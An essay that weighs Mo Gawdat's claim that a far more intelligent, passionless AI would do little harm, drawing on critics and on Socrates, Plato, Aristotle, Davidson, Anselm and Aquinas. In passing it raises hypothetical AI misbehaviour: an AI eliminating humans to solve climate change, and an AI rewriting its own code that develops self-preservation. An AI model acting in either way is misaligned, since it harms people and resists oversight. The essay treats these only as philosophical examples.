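# Is Human Wrongdoing Caused by Limited Intelligence, Ego, Fear and Greed?

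## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

According to the limited-intelligence account of human wrongdoing, people lie, exploit each other and go to war because they are not intelligent enough to see better courses of action, and because ego, fear and greed steer the intelligence they do have. Its supporters usually conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) far cleverer than any human, and free of those drives, would do little harm and might run the world better than people do. The idea resembles Socrates' doctrine that nobody does wrong knowingly, but its current form comes from arguments about AI. One of its most outspoken advocates is Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's arm for experimental technology. He wrote *Scary Smart* (2021), a book about where AI is heading.

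### Gawdat's argument

Gawdat made the case at length on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He thinks that giving AI full control would be "our salvation", though many people fear it would threaten humanity's existence, and that the trouble today is "our stupidity as humans". He said the only barrier to utopia is a capitalist mindset, which he described as "hunger for power, greed, ego". He gives fear a smaller role. Cheap weapons, such as the $3,000 drones that Yemen's Houthis send against American warships, make powerful people worry about the next threat, and he expects them to respond with surveillance and forced compliance.

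Gawdat doesn't think everyone shares these drives, and he disagreed when the host, Steven Bartlett, suggested that they are inherent in humans. He reckons that 98% of the people he knows wouldn't hit someone in the face, and he blames most killing on the few leaders who order it. This is a problem for the intelligence half of his diagnosis. If nearly everybody is harmless and has ordinary human intelligence, then ordinary intelligence can't be what sets the harmful few apart. The difference must be their drives or their power. Gawdat does see stupidity in the rest, whom he calls "gullible cheerleaders" for believing the stories that leaders tell to sell a war, but that only explains why people go along with harm, not why anyone starts it.

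Before the rescue, Gawdat expects a bad period under human direction that lasts 12 to 15 years, with the decline beginning in 2027. He says AI will magnify "the evil that men can do" during this period because stupid leaders will be in charge of very intelligent systems. He expects competition to then push those leaders to hand their decisions to AI, since if China gives AI control of its arsenal, America has to do the same. Fortune (2025) reported his conclusion that things can only improve once AI replaces "the evil people at the top". According to Info-Tech Research Group's summary of another interview, he also blames greed, power and unchecked capitalism for the dystopia, not AI itself. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *Mo Gawdat*, reported that at a talk in Barcelona in September 2026 he still expected the world to be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. He also told the audience that autonomous weapons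 had been the largest use of AI the previous year, and that the answer is to build as much ethical AI as possible.

In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat's main reason for expecting a much cleverer machine to be kinder is what he calls the minimum energy principle. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder and intelligence brings order to it. The more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so, just as anyone who could build a business for $200,000 would not spend a million on it. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, so he concludes that a superintelligent AI won't want to do it.

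In physics, the principle of minimum energy describes how certain systems settle into equilibrium, and it has no bearing on what minds want. The remaining example, founding a business, doesn't establish Gawdat's conclusion, because the founder has already chosen a goal and thrift only helps reach it with less waste. What counts as waste depends on the agent's goals, and an agent that doesn't value people loses nothing it values when they die. Bartlett raised a version of this objection, asking whether an AI built for efficiency would object to the demands people make on health services, or to his having children. Gawdat granted the point about health services and added that the AI wouldn't let Bartlett keep flying between London and California either. On children, he answered that life thrives by making more life, so rather than killing the tigers to save the deer, it makes more deer. That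 may be true, but his answer assumes that more life is better, a value that doesn't follow from thrift.

Gawdat (2023) makes a second argument in a speech to investors, *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*. He reasons that the more intelligent people become, the more they see that destroying a species is bad, and that a superintelligence, being more intelligent still, will agree. But he extrapolates from humans alone, and humans need the ecosystem to eat and breathe.

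Gawdat also has a different argument, about upbringing. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, a piece on his publisher's website, he compares preparing machines for ethical choices to raising children. In the 2023 speech the child is Superman, an infant alien whose superpower is intelligence. The power itself is not bad. If the parents tell the child to protect and serve, he becomes a hero, and if they want more money and dead enemies, he becomes a supervillain. When the book was new, the NZ Herald took his view to be that machines would have the power to crush humanity and, the way things were going, would probably want to. All of this is hard to reconcile with the energy argument, because if intelligence brought good ends with it, the child's upbringing wouldn't matter.

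### Allies and critics

Others reach parts of Gawdat's view by different routes. In the newspaper column *I'm sorry, Dave*, which includes a letter to humanity from an AI, Hull (2026) concludes that AI looks much better for human well-being than "the deluded and flawed humans" now in charge. Hull discloses that AI heavily influenced the column. "Deluded" describes a fault of understanding, while "flawed" covers nearly any fault, and people often combine the two this loosely.

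The newsletter writer Caitlin Johnstone separates limited intelligence from the other proposed causes. Johnstone (2026), in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, responds to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had written that superintelligence would create opportunities for everyone. Johnstone argues that for generations humanity has had the technology and resources to end extreme poverty and stop its wars, but that people with power and money prevent it. She compares Zuckerberg's proposal to a serial killer offering to end serial killing by making serial killers smarter.

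Gawdat's own figures support Johnstone's case. He puts world military spending in 2024 at $2.71 trillion and says that 10 to 12% of it, roughly $300 billion a year, would end extreme poverty. If that is anywhere near right, not knowing what to do isn't the obstacle. One could still argue that getting rival governments to agree on the transfer is a hard problem that better minds might solve. Johnstone would presumably reply that the negotiators don't want it solved.

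Gawdat and Johnstone both blame greed, and both expect greedy people with better AI to do more damage. They disagree about what happens once those people no longer control the AI. Johnstone addresses that case only at the end of her essay, where she asserts without argument that intelligence will never "magically add up to simple human morality". Cook (2026) takes a similar but darker position in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*. Cook blames "dumb billionaires" chasing power and profit, much as Gawdat does, but expects a superintelligence to care about people roughly as much as people care about ants.

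Other writers approach the question through AI. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people imagine AI rising against them because they attribute to it human emotions and drives that machines lack. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that stories of AI developing a will to survive and seizing resources reveal more about us than about language models. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already complained in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017).

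This projection argument supports Gawdat's idea of a machine without ego, fear or greed, but it doesn't show that the machine would be kind. Anyone who assumes that an AI lacks human drives must also assume that it lacks human sympathy, and Gawdat's picture of an AI that regards people as its parents is as much a human projection as the robot that hates them. A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used the same point against him, arguing that a mind built quite unlike a human one might behave in ways nobody can predict and needs no emotions to be a threat. Cashmore also concedes that living things can survive without any conscious desire to, and that an unfeeling AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself.

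### What the words mean

Suppose an accountant discovers that a contract she recommended has lost her firm $300,000, and she moves the loss into an account the auditors rarely open.

One can describe this as a mistake. She thinks next quarter's sales will cover the gap. She doesn't foresee that the bank will lend against the false figures, or that the gap will have tripled by the time somebody finds it. If she had been better at working out consequences, she would have reported the loss that afternoon.

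Another possible explanation is motive. She foresees all the consequences and hides the loss anyway. Perhaps she can't bear her colleagues knowing that she was wrong about the contract. That is ego, concern for one's own standing, including the need to be right and to look right. Perhaps she expects to lose her job and acts out of fear, the expectation of harm together with the push to avoid it. Or perhaps her bonus depends on the year's profit and she wants it, whoever ends up paying. That is greed, wanting more than one needs or is due with little regard for the harm to others. If any of these is the true explanation, making her more intelligent would only help her hide the loss better.

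Real cases mix the two. The accountant may believe in next quarter's sales because she is frightened, and then use her reasoning to justify that belief. When a drive steers intelligence in this way, the cure is less obvious, because better reasoning might help her see that the forecast is bad or help her defend it more persuasively.

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to ends across many kinds of task. In Thought Economics, Gawdat defines it similarly, as grasping complex concepts, solving problems and planning ahead. Capability is what an agent can bring about, which depends on tools, access and position as well as intelligence. The accountant has a password to the ledger and can move money, while a colleague in marketing who is just as clever cannot.

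A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with something else. The accountant hides the loss to keep her job, and keeps her job to pay for the house. If she wants the house to keep her family safe, and wants their safety for its own sake, then their safety is a final end. She uses intelligence at every step, but you can't work out someone's final ends from a list of what they are good at. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) made this point about machines, writing that those that can think are "neither for us nor against us" and that to suppose otherwise is to confuse intelligence with aspiration.

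### Three claims in one

The limited-intelligence account combines three claims. The *explanation claim* is that limited intelligence and the drives of ego, fear and greed together account for most human wrongdoing. The *removal claim* is that removing either the limits or the drives would remove most of the wrongdoing. The *machine claim* is that the same is true of AI, so a highly intelligent machine without those drives would do little harm.

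The explanation claim can be true while the removal claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 wrongs happen only when poor reasoning and a bad motive combine, 5 come from poor reasoning alone, 5 from a bad motive alone, and 10 from something else. The two causes explain 90 of the wrongs, and curing poor reasoning would leave only 15, the 5 that need just a bad motive and the 10 from something else. Suppose instead that 10 wrongs need both causes, 40 come from poor reasoning alone, 40 from a bad motive alone, and 10 from something else. The two causes still explain 90, but curing either one would leave 50. Showing that the two causes are behind most wrongdoing therefore doesn't show which mix is closer to the real one.

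Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that no other causes replace the ones removed. If candles caused nearly every house fire in a town, replacing them all with electric lamps could still lead to fires from bad wiring. People without ego, fear or greed might still do harm out of loyalty, obedience or indifference.

Even if the removal claim is true of people, the machine claim could still be false. A person without ego, fear and greed would still have affection, a dislike of causing pain and the habits of an upbringing, while a machine without them would have only whatever goals it has. Gawdat himself gives the best example. He told Thought Economics that an AI that is trying to solve climate change and doesn't have our interests in mind will first say that humans are the problem and get rid of them. An AI that does have our interests in mind will look for a way to keep people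 alive without fossil fuels. Neither machine is greedy or afraid, and nothing in the example makes one more intelligent than the other.

The claim about machines doesn't depend on the other two either. Developers might succeed in giving an AI good goals, and it might be harmless for that reason, whatever causes human wrongdoing.

### When the claim is true by definition

The machine claim becomes certain if "intelligence" is defined to include good ends. Gawdat comes close to defining it that way more than once. He writes that AI will find an answer that "favours abundance and that is pro-life", and that this is "the ultimate form of intelligence". In the 2025 interview he says that AI "by definition" will have our best interests in mind. He thinks that if somebody orders it to cut humanity from seven billion people to one, it will eventually see that this is the wrong objective, since any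 smart person would say so.

If being intelligent includes having good ends, then an intelligent machine has good ends by definition, but we learn nothing from this about the machines companies are building. A system might prove theorems, write software and plan a military campaign. To find out whether it was also "intelligent" in this richer sense, we would have to examine its ends, which are what we wanted to know about in the first place. The argument seems to prove more only because the word changes meaning partway through. Its premises are that machines will soon outdo people in intelligence (solving problems) and that intelligence (wisdom about what matters) favours life, and its conclusion is that the machines will favour life. Each premise may be true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

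The definitions of the drives can be stretched in the same way. If "greed" covers any motive that leads someone to do wrong, then greed explains all deliberate wrongdoing by definition, and the explanation is uninformative. The accountant who hides the loss to protect a sick colleague from dismissal isn't greedy in the ordinary sense, and the explanation claim is worth testing only if cases like hers can count against it.

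Even if intelligence is defined without reference to good ends, Gawdat could still be right. Minds that become good enough at learning and reasoning may in fact come to care about the right things. The opposing view, called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final end. Both are substantive claims about minds, so we can't choose between them by defining intelligence.

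## Does anyone do wrong knowingly?

The best philosophical support for the limited-intelligence account is moral intellectualism, the view that anyone who truly knows what is best will do it. Philosophers associate it with Socrates. If this view is true, an accountant who hides a loss cannot have seen clearly that she ought to report it. Ego, fear and greed would then be kinds of ignorance, and enough knowledge would cure them.

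### The argument in the *Protagoras*

The best-known argument for this view comes from Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates questions Protagoras, a celebrated sophist (a teacher paid to prepare young men for public life). Socrates says most people think a man can know what is best and still not do it, because he is governed by passion ("anger" in Benjamin Jowett's translation), pleasure, pain, love or fear. To them, knowledge is like a slave that any stronger force can drag about. Protagoras answers that it would be a disgrace for him, of all people, to deny that knowledge is the highest of human things.

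Socrates then works out what ordinary people would have to say if he questioned them. He takes the case of a man who gives in to food, drink or sex although he knows he shouldn't, and asks what is bad about these pleasures. People would say they are bad only because they later lead to disease and poverty, which are painful and rule out other pleasures. Similarly, people call painful things such as physical training, military service and cautery good because they lead to health, safety and wealth, and so to pleasure or relief from pain. Socrates challenges people to name any other end they have in view when they call something good or bad, and thinks they can't. On this view, the good is pleasure and the bad is pain, a position philosophers call ethical hedonism.

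If "good" and "pleasure" name the same thing, one word can replace the other. The popular explanation was that a man does what he knows to be bad because he is "overcome by pleasure". After the replacement, he does what he knows to be bad because he is overcome by the good. Socrates imagines a rude questioner asking whether the good was worth the bad. It can't have been, or the man would have made no mistake. Since only one kind of value is being compared, "not worth it" has to mean that there was less good than bad. The man has accepted more bad for less good or, in the other terms, more pain for less pleasure. Socrates thinks nobody would do that knowingly.

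Plato's Socrates argues that a pleasure now and a pain later differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain, and that a practised weigher puts near and far things on the same scales. Most people don't weigh like that, because tonight's pleasure looks larger than next month's pain, just as objects look larger from close up. Socrates calls this the power of appearance and says an art of measurement would save us from it. When people say they were overcome by pleasure, they have therefore made an error about size, which he calls "ignorance in the highest degree". He concludes that no one willingly goes after what they think is bad.

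Socrates treats fear in the same way, defining it as an "expectation of evil". On his account, a coward refuses to go to war because he has a false belief about what is dreadful, not because terror defeats his knowledge, and courage is the knowledge that corrects this belief. Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, reads the definition as making fear a belief about the future, and infers that Socrates would give a similar account of anger and appetite. The accountant's drives also fit this treatment, and the remedy for each is a more accurate estimate. If she hides the loss out of fear, she overestimates how bad dismissal would be compared with what will happen when the auditors find out. If she hides it for the bonus, she overestimates what the bonus is worth, and if for her reputation, she overestimates how bad the embarrassment would be.

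### A worked example

Psychologists often model this distortion with a formula for what they call hyperbolic discounting. Something of size A that lies D days in the future seems to have the value

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how quickly value shrinks with distance. Suppose a man could spend his rent money on a night out. The night would give him 10 units of pleasure, and trouble with his landlord ten days later would give him 25 units of pain. Let k be 0.2 per day.

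| When he considers it | How large the pleasure seems | How large the pain seems |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the night out | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Two days before | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| One day before | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| On the night | 10 | 8.3 |
| When the rent is due | (past) | 25 |

Ten days before the night out, the pain seems larger, and he would say he was staying in if asked. About 40 hours before, the pleasure begins to seem larger, and he ends up going out, although he has learned nothing new about the night or the landlord. His preference changes because the formula makes value drop steeply over the first few days of distance and more slowly after that. As both events approach, the pleasure, which is nearer, therefore grows faster than the pain. If value shrank by the same percentage for each day of distance, the two would keep the same ratio, and whichever seemed larger ten days before would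 still seem larger on the night.

In this example, the art of measurement is multiplication. The man knows that a ten-day distance divides everything by 3, so he multiplies 8.3 by 3, gets 25, and sees that the night isn't worth it. Does he stay at home?

That depends on what V measures. If it measures how large he believes the pain to be, the calculation corrects his belief, and Socrates can expect him to stay in. But if V measures how strongly the prospect moves him, he might correct the belief and still want the night out as much as before. *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good* (Pasnau, 2021) discusses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures the lines stops believing that they differ, though they still look different. It's easy to trust the ruler because we only want to see the lines as they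 are, whereas the man with the rent money also wants to go out. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose work Stroud and Svirsky discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, argues that a reward close at hand can move people more than they think it is worth. If Mele is right, knowing the formula won't always stop the man from going out.

The calculation would do more good ten days earlier. While the pain still seems larger, the man can pay the rent in advance, or form what another philosopher, Richard Holton, calls a resolution, an intention made to withstand a temptation one expects to feel. Intelligence helps, because he has to understand his own reversals to plan around them, so the limited-intelligence account is right about some lapses. But the plan also depends on what he wants, which at that distance is to pay the rent.

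### What the argument depends on

The substitution works only if pleasure is the sole good. Protagoras is wary of that idea at first, saying that living pleasantly is good if one takes pleasure in honourable things. Anyone who values something else for its own sake, such as keeping a promise, can also resist the argument. "He broke his word because pleasure overcame him" still makes sense to them, because pleasure and keeping a promise are different kinds of good. Socrates invites his imaginary opponents to take back their answer if they can think of a good other than pleasure.

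Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, thinks neither Socrates nor Plato believes in hedonism here. Socrates borrows it from the public to use against them, and there is a joke at the sophists' expense when they agree to it too. Wolfsdorf thinks the popular explanation contradicts itself. If the good overcame the man, what he did must have contained more good than bad, but if he made a mistake, it must have contained more bad than good.

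This is a neat reading, but the contradiction depends on taking "overcome" to mean "outweigh in value". Ordinary people presumably mean that the pleasure had more force, and a pleasure can have more force without having more value, just as a loud speaker with a poor case can win a debate. To rule that out, Socrates would need the further premise that people always choose what they think will be most pleasant. Clark, in *The Strength of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*, warns that if Socrates relied on this premise he would probably be begging the question. Clark takes the passage to argue only that pleasure can't overcome knowledge, which leaves open whether people sometimes act against what they merely believe.

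Pasnau also limits the conclusion, for a different reason. He argues that any other single value could replace pleasure, because the argument depends on all value being of one kind. Suppose a nurse about to take your blood offers you two equally effective needles, one that you will hardly feel and one that hurts. Choosing the painful one would be unintelligible, because the needles differ only in how much they hurt. In most choices, the options differ in other ways too. Shoes and groceries both have prices, so they can be compared on one scale, but someone can still find shoes irresistible while knowing that other purchases are worth more. On Pasnau's reading, weakness of will is impossible only for a person who sees through such differences in every choice and responds only to the amount of value. He thinks that such people are very rare and that the rest of us may regularly give in to temptation.

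Pasnau finds a separate and much shorter argument in the exchange where Protagoras agrees that knowledge rules. There, "knowledge" means an ideal that includes acting on what one knows, so anyone who does wrong lacks knowledge in this sense. The reasoning is sound, but it makes moral intellectualism true by definition, much as Gawdat's argument is true if "intelligence" includes good ends. It gives no reason to expect that someone who is better at learning and solving problems will have this kind of knowledge.

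### Best for whom?

All the pains Socrates mentions, including disease and poverty, fall on the man who enjoys the pleasures. But much wrongdoing harms other people. In *Socrates on Weakness of Will*, lecture notes for an MIT philosophy course, Haslanger separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The prudential claim is that nobody willingly does what is bad for himself, and the moral claim is that nobody willingly does what is morally wrong.

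The prudential claim is somewhat plausible, and Plato argues for it in another dialogue, the *Meno*. When people want something bad, they want it because they think it is good. Haslanger's example is a quiche that someone has unknowingly made with poisonous mushrooms. Someone who knew that the quiche would harm her wouldn't want it. The moral claim is harder to believe, because people care about things besides morality. Haslanger imagines winning the lottery, judging that it would be far better to give the money to charity, and buying a second home in the Caribbean anyway. The buyer need not be mistaken about what she will enjoy.

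The rent example shows the gap if the pain falls on somebody else. The man still gets 10 units of pleasure from the night out, but he has taken the money from a flatmate, who will suffer the 25 units of pain and never find out who did it. He can measure both amounts perfectly and still go out, because he gains 10 units himself and loses none. Using the art of measurement, he can work out how large the pain is, but not whether to include his flatmate's pain in the decision. For those 25 units to count, he has to care about his flatmate or about not being a thief.

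Plato tried to close the gap by arguing that wrongdoing always harms the wrongdoer. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates maintains that doing injustice is worse than suffering it. In the *Protagoras*, he gets the sophists to agree that honourable actions are good and so, given hedonism, pleasant. If this is right, the thief has miscalculated after all, because he has harmed himself more than he knows, and the prudential claim implies the moral one. But the argument then depends on a theory of what makes a human life go well, and a thief can be very intelligent without believing that theory.

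### Plato's divided soul

Plato later moved away from the idea that ignorance alone explains such lapses. In the *Republic* he argues that the soul has three parts: reason, which calculates and seeks the truth; spirit, which gets angry and cares about honour; and appetite, which wants food, drink, sex and money. He tells the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses at a place of execution outside Athens and was disgusted with himself for wanting to look. He covered his face for a while, but then ran up to the bodies, cursing his wide-open eyes and telling them to take their fill of the sight. Leontius doesn't seem to have misjudged how pleasant the view would be, since he is angry with himself even while he looks.

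As Pasnau points out, Plato reuses the comparison with optical illusions to reach a very different result. In the *Protagoras*, measuring makes the appearance powerless, but in Book X of the *Republic*, one part of the soul accepts the measurement while another still goes by the appearance. Plato takes this conflict as evidence that the soul has parts.

If Plato is right, wrongdoing has more than one source. Ego belongs roughly to spirit and greed to appetite, and neither is an error in reasoning, because spirit and appetite don't reason. Reason can rule only if the other parts have learned to follow it, which is why Plato gives the guardians of his ideal city years of music and physical training before any philosophy. This fits the half of the limited-intelligence account that blames the drives, but it counts against the hope that more intelligence would be enough to prevent wrongdoing.

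### Aristotle on weakness and vice

Aristotle says in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts, but he doesn't simply side with the public. He asks what kind of ignorance is involved if the weak-willed person acts in ignorance, because the person certainly doesn't think he ought to give in before the temptation arrives.

Aristotle answers that someone can have knowledge without using it, as people do when they are asleep, mad or drunk. Strong passion has a similar effect. A person in that state may still say the right things, but this doesn't prove he is using his knowledge, since a drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles and an actor can speak lines he doesn't mean. Suppose a man holds a rule against tasting some sweet thing, but also thinks that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet. His appetite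 for pleasure leads him to taste it. He still knows the rule, but he doesn't apply it to the thing in front of him. Aristotle admits that Socrates was partly right, because passion overcomes the man's perception of the particular case but not his general knowledge.

Persuasion is the usual cure for a wrong opinion, but such a man already has the right one, so more argument won't help him. Aristotle illustrates this with a proverb: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?"

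Aristotle distinguishes the weak-willed person from the vicious one, such as the self-indulgent man who thinks he ought always to pursue the pleasure in front of him. The self-indulgent man acts by choice, sometimes with hardly any appetite, and doesn't repent. Aristotle compares the weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws, which are wicked.

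Aristotle's account of the self-indulgent man partly vindicates Socrates. The man does what he believes he should, and Aristotle says that "vice is unconscious of itself", so he isn't doing wrong knowingly. Aristotle considers and rejects the idea that he is easier to reform than the weak-willed man, since he could be shown that his principle is false. He thinks argument doesn't teach people their starting points in conduct, any more than in mathematics. People get them from nature or habit, and a man with the wrong ones can reason from them correctly.

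Aristotle also separates cleverness from practical wisdom, which are similar as forms of reasoning but differ in purpose. A clever person can be weak-willed, but a practically wise person can't, because practical wisdom includes having a good character and acting on what one knows. Intelligence is closer to what Aristotle calls cleverness, so although his wise person comes close to the Socratic ideal, this is not evidence that intelligence makes people good.

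### Hare and Davidson

The British philosopher R. M. Hare was a modern defender of Socrates. As Stroud explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare starts from the idea that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct. The accountant's judgement "I ought to report the loss" must therefore answer the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thinks only a command to herself, "Let me report the loss", can answer it. Sincerely agreeing to such a command means carrying it out, if she is able to and the moment has come. So if she could report the loss now and doesn't, she doesn't really judge that she ought to.

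Hare explains away the apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people can't do what they judge best. Hare regards Medea, the mother in Greek myth who kills her own children, as helpless before her emotions. Others use "ought" in inverted commas. When the accountant says that she ought to report the loss, she may mean only that most people would say she ought to.

Both things surely happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment for each diner. He is tempted and takes two. He doesn't snatch or lose control, and he remarks that we often give in "with calm and even with finesse". Somebody else presumably goes without, so this is a small wrong as well as a lapse. To keep his theory, Hare would have to say that Austin either couldn't help it or saw nothing really wrong with it, and there is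 no independent reason to believe either.

Hare worried that if people could judge an act best and still not do it, "best" would guide action no more than "roundest" does, and nobody finds it odd when a person fails to pick up the roundest stone on a beach. On a milder view, motivational internalism, judging an act right brings some motive to do it, though another motive may be stronger.

In a 1970 paper, the American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show how weakness of will is possible while accepting two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that people who judge one act better than another want to do it more. The second is that if they want to do it more and think themselves free to do either, they will do it if they intentionally do one of the two. Davidson distinguished the judgement that reporting the loss looks better in the light of all the considerations from the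 judgement that reporting it simply is better. Stroud compares the first judgement to the detective Hercule Poirot noticing that all the evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Davidson thought the weak-willed person makes only the first judgement. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks the principle that one should do what all the available reasons favour.

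Most philosophers after Davidson think this leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. When a friend points out that the reasons for stopping are stronger, Sam agrees and draws the conclusion, but keeps drinking: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

A follower of Socrates could answer that Sam briefly changes his mind each time he lifts the glass. Nobody can refute that by observation, and Davidson granted that weak-willed actions can't be proven to exist, though he was certain that they do. But if we treat every lapse as proof of a brief change of mind, no lapse could ever count as evidence against Socrates. It seems more reasonable to believe Sam and accept that people sometimes do what they know to be worse.

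Acting against one's judgement isn't always bad, however. In a case Jonathan Bennett made famous, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When the chance comes, he can't bring himself to do it. Huck is weak by his own standards, but if he had acted on his judgement, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

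## Could a being with full knowledge and no passions do wrong?

In the cases so far of people acting against their better judgement, Sam was depressed and had been drinking, Leontius had an appetite that disgusted him, and Austin wanted more ice cream. A follower of Socrates can always suspect that desire clouded their judgement when they acted. A better test would be a wrongdoer with an excellent mind and no appetites, and medieval philosophers found one in the fallen angels.

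### The angel as a test case

In the Christian story, God created all the angels good, but some, led by Lucifer, the highest angel, turned against God and became demons. Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, explains why this became a philosophical problem once scholars in western Europe rediscovered Aristotle's theory of action. Aristotle traced wrongdoing to ignorance, passion or bad habits. The angels had no bodies and so no bodily passions, no earlier wrongdoing and so no bad habits, and far more understanding than any human. Aristotle would have thought it absurd that such a being could choose wrongly.

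Readers don't have to believe in angels to use the case, because whether angels could have fallen is a question about minds and choices, separate from the theological question of whether any did. Hoffmann compares the case to modern philosophers' thought experiments. In the Catholic University of America's *What can angels teach us about free will*, he points out that upbringing, emotions and peer pressure shape human decisions so much that it's hard to say when anyone has made a really free one, but these influences almost disappear with angels.

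The angel seems to lack both the limits and the drives that explain wrongdoing on the limited-intelligence account. If the angel can still do wrong, high intelligence and freedom from passion don't guarantee good conduct.

Full knowledge and a lack of passions might still make wrongdoing rarer. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that more angels stayed loyal than fell, because sin goes against an angel's natural inclination, and what goes against nature happens less often. He expected sin to be more common among humans because the pleasures of the senses attract most of them.

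### Anselm's two inclinations

Anselm of Canterbury discussed the case around the end of the eleventh century in a short dialogue called *On the Fall of the Devil*. According to Wood's reconstruction in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* (2016), God offered every angel the gift of persevering in the good. Satan wanted this gift, but he wanted something else more, and he couldn't have both. Anselm doesn't say what the other thing was, only that it was a real good, which God later gave to the loyal angels as a reward. So Satan wanted a good thing that he had no right to yet, and he did so without wanting evil or mistaking something bad for something good.

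Anselm explains how a being with only good desires could do wrong. In his view, the will has two inclinations, one towards benefit, meaning one's own advantage, and one towards justice. Both are good, but they can conflict, and neither forces the will to follow it.

As a crude illustration with invented numbers, suppose that staying loyal scores 10 for justice and 6 for benefit, while taking the forbidden good scores 0 for justice and 10 for benefit. An angel who weights justice and benefit equally will stay loyal, since loyalty averages 8 and the forbidden good 5. If he instead gives justice a weight of 0.2 and benefit a weight of 0.8, he will take the forbidden good, which now scores 8 to loyalty's 6.8. He can know all four scores exactly and still choose either option. He can even know that justice ought to count for more and still take the forbidden good, since knowing the right weights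 isn't the same as using them. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates measures everything on the single scale of pleasure, so there are no weights to misapply.

Anselm says that Satan preferred the forbidden good "simply because he willed it", and that nothing else moved his will. Many modern interpreters accept that the explanation stops there, but Wood doesn't. He agrees that Anselm has shown how the choice could be free and could be Satan's own, but he thinks it is harder to explain why a rational being would make it. If a benefactor offered someone a choice between a fortune and jumping out of a window twenty storeys up, and he jumped, we wouldn't be satisfied to hear that he was free to do so, or that he just wanted to jump more.

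Wood tries to solve the harder problem with a model borrowed from the economics of consumer preference, in which Satan's choice is rational from his own point of view. If such a model works, it counts against the limited-intelligence account, because Satan's reasoning would contain no mistake for a better mind to correct.

Anselm's devil knows that he ought not to will what he wills, but he can't know that God will punish him. That knowledge could well have changed what he did, but only by giving him a selfish reason to stay loyal. Because he already knew that the choice was wrong, his ignorance of the punishment doesn't explain everything, though a defender of Socrates might say it does.

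### Aquinas and the rule left unconsidered

Aquinas accepts Aristotle's principle that people choose what seems good to them, so he has to explain what went wrong in the angel's thinking. His first answer, from the 1250s, was that the angel made a practical error. In a passage that Pasnau introduces in *On Fallen Angels*, Aquinas says that something can look right in one respect but be wrong to choose, all things considered. The angel chose on the basis of the partial view. According to Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*, Aquinas had stopped calling this an error by about 1260. He now said that what the angel judged good was good, and that its only failure was not considering the higher good that its own good should have served.

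He develops this answer in the *Summa Theologiae*, in the question that New Advent titles *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, by distinguishing two ways of going wrong. An adulterer chooses something bad in itself, which requires a mistake, usually because passion or habit makes this particular act look good to him at the time. But a person can also choose something good while ignoring the rule that governs it, like someone who prays without following the order that the Church has laid down. This person needn't believe anything false and lacks only "consideration of the things which ought to be considered". Satan went wrong in the second way, by seeking his own happiness through his own power instead of accepting it as a gift from God.

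Aquinas thinks every created being can do wrong. A woodcarver can carve badly because he has to follow a standard outside himself. If his hand were the standard for good carving, he couldn't make a mistake. Aquinas thinks that only God's will is its own standard. The argument also works without the theology, because it applies to any agent whose wanting something doesn't make it right.

The angel's failure to consider the rule might support Socrates' claim that no one knowingly does wrong. When the angel chooses, its thinking has a gap, much like that of Aristotle's man who knows the rule about sweet things but isn't using it. Aristotle could blame the man's gap on his appetite, but the angel has no such appetite. We therefore need to ask whether the angel could have considered the rule.

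If the angel couldn't have considered the rule, its mind was limited after all and Socrates was right, but then it's hard to see why anyone should blame the angel. If it could have considered the rule and didn't, the fault lies in how it used its mind. Aquinas takes this second view. Hoffmann (2020) explains in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall* that, on Aquinas's view, what the angels know doesn't determine how they use it, because that is up to the will. In his late work *On Evil*, Aquinas compares this to a carpenter and his ruler. The carpenter does nothing wrong by not holding the ruler all the time, and the fault begins only when he cuts without it. Aquinas adds that we needn't look for any cause of this neglect beyond the freedom of the will.

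Aquinas seems to keep Socrates' wording but give up his claim that knowledge is enough to prevent wrongdoing, since this angel had all the knowledge it needed and still did wrong. One could reply that real knowledge includes attending to what one knows at the right moment, but that would again make Socrates right by definition.

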